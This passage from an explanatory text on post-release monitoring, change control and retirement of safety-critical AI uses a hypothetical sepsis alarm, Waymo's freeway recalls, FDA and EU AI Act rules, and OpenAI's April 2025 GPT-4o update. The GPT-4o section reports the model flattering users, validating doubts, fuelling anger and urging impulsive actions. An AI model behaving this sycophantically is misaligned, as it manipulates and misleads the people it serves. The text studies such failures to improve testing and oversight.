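- **11 and 19 April:** in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place.
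- **18 May:** in the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again.
- **8 June:** Waymo's safety board decided on a recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles.
- **16 to 29 June:** the company updated the software, and began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

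Similar events occurred in the autumn. California's vehicle regulator reported that three cars had entered restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and that another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. The regulator called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. On 11 November, the regulator barred them from the state's freeways, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

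Waymo issued two more recalls within days. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that they cover all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries related to the closed lanes and was still developing a remedy when it announced the recalls.

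The crash comparison and the recalls are consistent. A car that enters a construction zone without hitting anyone adds nothing to a count of injury crashes, however dangerous the event was. The comparison also covers all kinds of driving. Waymo opened its freeway service only in November 2025, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, so city streets probably account for most of the mileage. Reviewing individual events revealed the freeway hazard before it caused an injury. A hospital could similarly review patients whom Alarm B missed but a nurse found in time.

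Waymo's experience is also a reason to keep monitoring after a correction. The company recalled its software in December 2025 because cars were passing stopped school buses. In November 2026, the road safety agency began to examine whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents had occurred after the date Waymo said the new software was fully in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. A fix to a learned system can leave some errors in place and add others, so the system's maker has to count incidents after the update, in addition to getting any approval the update needs.

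### Cost, privacy and false alarms

Monitoring uses staff time that a hospital could spend on patients. If a doctor needs 15 minutes per record, reviewing 100 silent patients takes 25 hours a month and finds about one missed case. The targeted search finds more missed cases in the same time, so a small hospital might reasonably review 20 random records a month and use the remaining time to review patients who became seriously ill. Rao and colleagues report that some organisations may avoid monitoring because it costs too much.

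Hospitals can reduce the burden of monitoring by sharing the work. Ten hospitals like this one would together have about 833 sepsis cases a month, and the limit for their combined chart would be 202 misses. If detection fell to 75% at all ten, the combined chart would trigger a review in about seven months out of ten, compared with one month in 21 for a single hospital's chart. But if detection fell to 60% at only one hospital, the combined chart would trigger a review in only about one month in 16, because results from the other nine would mask the decline. The maker therefore needs the combined chart to find small, general declines, and each hospital still needs its own chart to find local ones.

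Sharing data also raises privacy questions. Alarm B's maker could draw a control chart from each hospital's monthly counts, without patients' names. To find out why misses had increased, however, it would need details such as patients' age, illnesses and medication, and a few of these can identify someone on a small ward. Rao and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between privacy and the level of detail. A sensible compromise is for hospitals to send counts routinely and release individual records, with safeguards, only when a chart triggers a review.

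Checking for discrimination makes the problem harder, because the hospital has to record ethnicity and then divide its cases into small groups. The group with 200 sepsis cases a year has about 17 a month, and a comparable limit for it is nine misses a month. If detection in this group fell to 60%, the chart would signal in only about one month in five, although the same fall across the whole hospital would show up almost at once. Failures that affect smaller groups therefore take longer to notice. A CUSUM or pooled data from several hospitals would shorten the delay, with some further loss of privacy.

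Monitors can also produce too many warnings of their own. A team that checked 50 charts every day, each with a limit of three standard deviations, would get about 49 false signals a year, or roughly one a week. The staff might then ignore the charts, as nurses ignore an alarm that sounds too often. It is better to require action on only a few charts, such as those for missed cases, missing laboratory results and unanswered alarms. The team can use the other charts to look for causes once one of these has signalled.

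## Updates and retraining

When monitoring shows that an alarm is missing more patients, its maker will usually want to change it. The change can also cause harm, so engineers follow a set procedure for changing safety-related software. Alarm B's maker can use most of this procedure, but one step is almost no help.

### Conventional change control

To repair Alarm A's lactate fault, the maker would go through five steps:

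1. **Describe the change.** The program will show "not assessed" instead of reading a missing lactate result as zero.
2. **Trace what it affects.** An engineer finds every part of the program that uses the lactate value. One is a daily report that expects a number and would crash on a blank.
3. **Revisit the hazards.** If 12,000 of the hospital's 20,000 patients never have a lactate test, the message could appear about 33 times a day, and nurses might stop reading it. The maker could show it only when the heart rate is above 90, because at lower rates the alarm stays silent whatever the lactate result.
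4. **Run regression tests.** Testers repeat the old tests to check that everything still works, and add new ones for missing results.
5. **Approve the change.** Someone with the necessary authority reviews the evidence and releases a numbered version.

Steps 2 and 3 make up the change impact analysis, which the maker uses to decide where to concentrate its testing. If the temperature display never uses lactate, it needs only a light check. Tracing can miss connections, such as two tasks that interfere only when they run at the same time, so testers also repeat tests on parts that the change shouldn't affect.

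Tracing which outputs a change affects is of little use for a retrained model, because retraining can alter the whole model and therefore every patient's score. The maker can still trace changes to the code around the model, but it has no good reason to leave any group of patients out when it tests the retrained model.

### An update that harms one ward

Suppose the maker retrains Alarm B on newer records, then runs the old and new versions on a year of the hospital's sepsis cases:

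| | Sepsis cases | Old version catches | New version catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney ward | 100 | 80 (80%) | 60 (60%) |
| All other wards | 900 | 720 (80%) | 783 (87%) |
| Whole hospital | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 843 (84.3%) |

The update reduces missed cases from 200 to 157 across the hospital but doubles them from 20 to 40 on the kidney ward. It would pass a test that only requires 80% detection across the hospital. Because the kidney ward has only a tenth of the cases, detection there could fall to 17% before the hospital's rate dropped below 80%.

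The obvious remedy is to set a separate limit for each ward, such as a maximum fall of five percentage points, but a 400-case test would include only about 40 cases from the kidney ward. If the old version caught 32 of them and the new one caught 24, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 68–92% and 45–75%. Because these intervals overlap, the maker might attribute the difference to chance.

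Comparing the versions patient by patient gives a clearer answer. Suppose the new version misses 10 of the 40 patients that the old one caught, and catches two that the old one missed. If the two versions were equally good, each of these 12 disagreements could go either way, like a coin toss. The probability that at least 10 would go against the new version is:

P = (1 + 12 + 66) / 2¹² ≈ 0.02

That is a good reason to hold the update. But a maker that checked ten wards this way would have about an 18% chance of seeing at least one result this bad by luck, so it should test more cases from the ward before drawing a firm conclusion.

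Limits for each ward protect only the groups that somebody chose to check. The paired comparison also produces a list of patients whom only the old version caught. Suppose the full year's cases include 55 such patients, 25 of them on the kidney ward. Sorting the list by ward would reveal that cluster, and sorting it by age or medication might reveal others.

The maker also needs to compare each new version with the original. If the tests allow each update to lose two percentage points of detection on the kidney ward compared with the previous version, five updates could reduce detection there from 80% to 70% without failing a test.

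The hospital would have to weigh 63 more cases caught elsewhere against 20 more missed on the kidney ward. It could avoid that choice by keeping the old version on the kidney ward until a better one is ready, though the maker would then have to maintain and monitor two versions.

### A better model or easier patients

Test patients have to change over time too, because old records may no longer resemble the people on the wards. This makes scores from different years hard to compare. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, propose three measures for devices that makers update in steps:

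- **Learning** is the new version's score on the new test data minus the old version's score on the same data.
- **Potential** is the old version's score on the old data minus its score on the new data. A high value means that the new data is harder for the old version.
- **Retention** is the new version's average score on earlier test sets, with more weight on recent ones.

The change in the reported score equals learning minus potential. Suppose the old Alarm B detected 80% of last year's cases, and the new version detects 84% of this year's. That could happen in very different ways:

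| What happened | Old version on this year's cases | Learning | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cases became easier | 84% | 0 points | −4 points |
| The cases became harder, and the model improved | 70% | 14 points | 10 points |

Burgon and colleagues at the FDA tested the measures on X-ray classifiers, changing the mix of image sources over four updates. When the mix changed gradually, learning kept pace with potential and retention stayed fairly stable. When only the model's last layer could change, performance declined, and low learning scores explained the decline. In a faster shift between three populations, the best score came at the step where the new data was easiest for the previous version of the model.

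The researchers created these shifts themselves, so they knew the cause of each change, but a hospital usually would not know this. All three measures are also averages, so Alarm B's maker would have to calculate them for each ward. Otherwise, good retention across the hospital could hide the extra misses on the kidney ward.

### Predetermined change control plans

In the United States, a maker generally needs the FDA's permission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety, so each retraining of Alarm B could require a new application. A December 2022 law lets the FDA authorise a plan for future changes along with the device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a change that follows the plan does not need a supplementary application if the device remains safe and effective. The law is not limited to AI, so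 Alarm A's maker could have a plan too, perhaps for connecting new laboratory equipment.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. The FDA issued the current final version in August 2025, with the same three parts:

| Part | Content | Possible entry for Alarm B |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes planned, and the reason for each | Retrain once a year to reduce false alarms |
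| Modification protocol | Methods for managing data, retraining, testing and releasing updates | Let no ward lose more than five points of detection |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together | With fewer false alarms, nurses may trust silence more |

The 2024 text recommends testing each new version against both the original and the previous one. If a version fails and the maker can't resolve the cause, the maker should record the failure and not release that version. The FDA also suggests that makers consider when to return devices to an earlier version.

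One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive care alarm much like Alarm B. Its maker plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms while keeping detection within a fixed margin of the original's. A version that meets these criteria can go to hospitals without a new application. In a second scenario, the retrained model can also predict a crisis before it begins. The maker needs a new application to advertise this, because the plan included no method for testing predictions.

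Even a planned change has to be tested the way the plan describes. In another example, a maker retrains ventilator software as planned but has to use a different standard for the correct answers, so it needs a new application. If Alarm B's plan required two doctors to confirm each sepsis case, its maker couldn't switch to billing codes to save money without a new application.

A plan would stop the kidney ward update only if its criteria covered individual wards. The FDA asks makers which high-risk groups they need to evaluate, but the makers propose the groups and margins. The intensive care example gives only an overall margin for detection. A reviewer who approved a similar plan for Alarm B would allow the harmful update in advance.

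These plans let a maker update quickly, which gives it less reason to leave a declining model in place. However, the FDA approves the method before anyone has seen the results, and relies on the maker to follow it. The guidance is not binding, but departing from an authorised plan can lead to seizure of the product or a court order. Outsiders may find a plan hard to judge. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) cites audits in which FDA submissions lacked the technical detail needed to evaluate a model's reliability and changes.

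The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life cycle has been in draft since January 2025. According to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), the agency has moved it from a lower-priority list to the group of documents it most wants to finish in fiscal 2027. The agency also plans draft guidance on generative AI. In August, it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on testing and monitoring, among other subjects (FDA, 2026).

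### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial.

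Alarm B does not learn between updates, so the rule for systems that continue to learn may not cover it. But the definition already excludes planned changes, and yearly retraining within documented limits would probably count as planned. An update that reduced detection on the kidney ward to 60% would be hard to defend as planned if the documentation set a maximum fall of five points. Medical device law may separately require the outside body that assessed Alarm B to approve a significant change.

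A company that sells software for ranking job applicants usually assesses its own product, so it can both set the limits on its future changes and judge whether those limits are adequate.

A hospital that substantially modified Alarm B, for instance by retraining it on data from its own patients in a way the maker had not planned, would become the provider of the modified system and take on the provider's duties as well.

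A different test applies to companies that modify general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines set a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Afdideh and colleagues report Hacker and Holweg's objection that some techniques can substantially change a model's behaviour with very little computing. One is activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs. The objection is sound because computing power, though easy to measure, is a poor guide to which hazards need to be reassessed.

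Afdideh and colleagues instead classify 48 techniques by what changes, why, what data the change needs, how long it lasts, how much of the model it affects and what kind of model it is. A change log with these details would be much more useful than one with only the entry "fine-tuned", which can mean anything from adjusting the whole model to adding a small component. However, the classification leaves out output-filtering rules, which can matter just as much to safety.

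The kind of change also affects how much the maker can predict. Lowering Alarm B's threshold can only add alarms, so the alarm will still go off for every patient it caught before, but retraining could make it miss some of them.

### When a supplier changes the model

Suppose a later version of Alarm B uses another company's language model to read nurses' notes for signs such as confusion. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can update it without Alarm B's maker installing anything, and the update may change Alarm B's scores. Makers of conventional software also depend on other companies' components, but they can often choose when to install a new version.

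Alarm B's maker should ask for a model version that will not change, advance notice of updates, and enough time to test a replacement. It could also send the same 200 invented notes to the model every day and investigate any change in the answers. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. A small company may still have little power to negotiate the details. The fixed version is also available only until the supplier withdraws it, and the maker then has to test a new model on the supplier's schedule.

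### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

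OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good, but no release test measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off |

OpenAI released the update because users had responded favourably, and later called this the wrong decision. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by Fortune (2025), pointed out that the company's own specification prohibited sycophancy. But nobody had turned that requirement into a test that could stop a release.

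The user trial was a poor substitute because people may enjoy flattery, so a more sycophantic model could get higher approval while being worse for its users. Alarm B's maker would make a similar mistake if it judged an update by how much nurses liked it, since nurses might prefer a version that rarely sounded.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. This supports the FDA's recommendation to assess the cumulative effect of changes as well as each one separately.

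OpenAI recovered quickly. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that something was wrong, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and was possible because it still had a working copy. Alarm B's maker would need a working older version too, and would have to check that it could still read the hospital's current data.

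Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over behaviour problems, even if the evidence was a tester's impression and not a measurement. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates and promised to explain the known limitations of even small updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, so a hospital whose staff used ChatGPT would have had no warning that it needed to check anything.

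### When to reopen the hazard analysis

A planned update is only one reason to return to the hazard analysis. For Alarm B, the list should include at least these events:

| Event | What to re-examine |
|---|---|
| A control chart signals, or a missed patient is seriously harmed | The cause, and the estimated risk |
| A nurse finds a missed patient in time | Whether other patients share the same condition |
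| A new type of ward starts using the alarm | The permitted uses, and detection on that ward |
| A common treatment or the definition of sepsis changes | The training labels and test cases |
| A laboratory changes its equipment, units or opening hours | Input checks and missing results |
| The hospital reduces staffing or changes nurses' rounds | The assumption that nurses will find missed patients |
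| Another program starts reading the scores | How that program treats a low score |
| A supplier changes or withdraws a model | All tests that depend on it |

Most of these events could affect Alarm A too. The list is useful only if each event has an owner. The laboratory manager needs to know whom to tell about new equipment, because the maker can't see the purchase order.

Official instructions do not always give clear guidance on retraining. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed an invented AI project and an ordinary software project through the Pentagon's rules for buying software. The main rules gave weak or no direction on when to retrain a model, how to trace its versions or how to manage declining performance. Supplementary documents filled some of the gaps but left project offices to interpret them. The study examined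 planning documents for an invented project, so real offices may do better or worse than their instructions suggest.

### Retirement

A maker should decide in advance what would lead it to retire a system. Alarm B, for example, could be retired if its detection rate falls below 70% on any important ward and no update passes the tests. It could also be retired if the supplier decides to withdraw the model or a clearly better alarm becomes available.

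Switching the alarm off can also cause harm. Before the hospital had an alarm, 100 patients a year suffered serious harm. If nurses have come to rely on Alarm B and would now overlook 30% of sepsis patients without it, instead of the earlier 20%, the rate after the switch-off would be 150 a year. If their old habits took three months to return, about 12 more patients would suffer serious harm than if the hospital had never bought the alarm.

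Before the hospital withdraws the alarm, it should restore regular checks or run a tested replacement alongside the alarm for a while. It can withdraw the alarm one ward at a time so that a problem affects fewer patients. The old screen must not keep showing a patient's last score, and any program that reads the scores must treat a missing score as "not assessed" rather than "low risk".

The maker's duties continue after the last hospital stops using the system. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the technical documentation for ten years after placing the system on the market. It would be sensible to keep the final model, its test results and the hazard log as well, because a family may ask years later why no alarm sounded. Patient records need a separate decision, since privacy law may require the maker to delete data it no longer needs. The maker should decide what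 to keep while the people who understand the system still work there.
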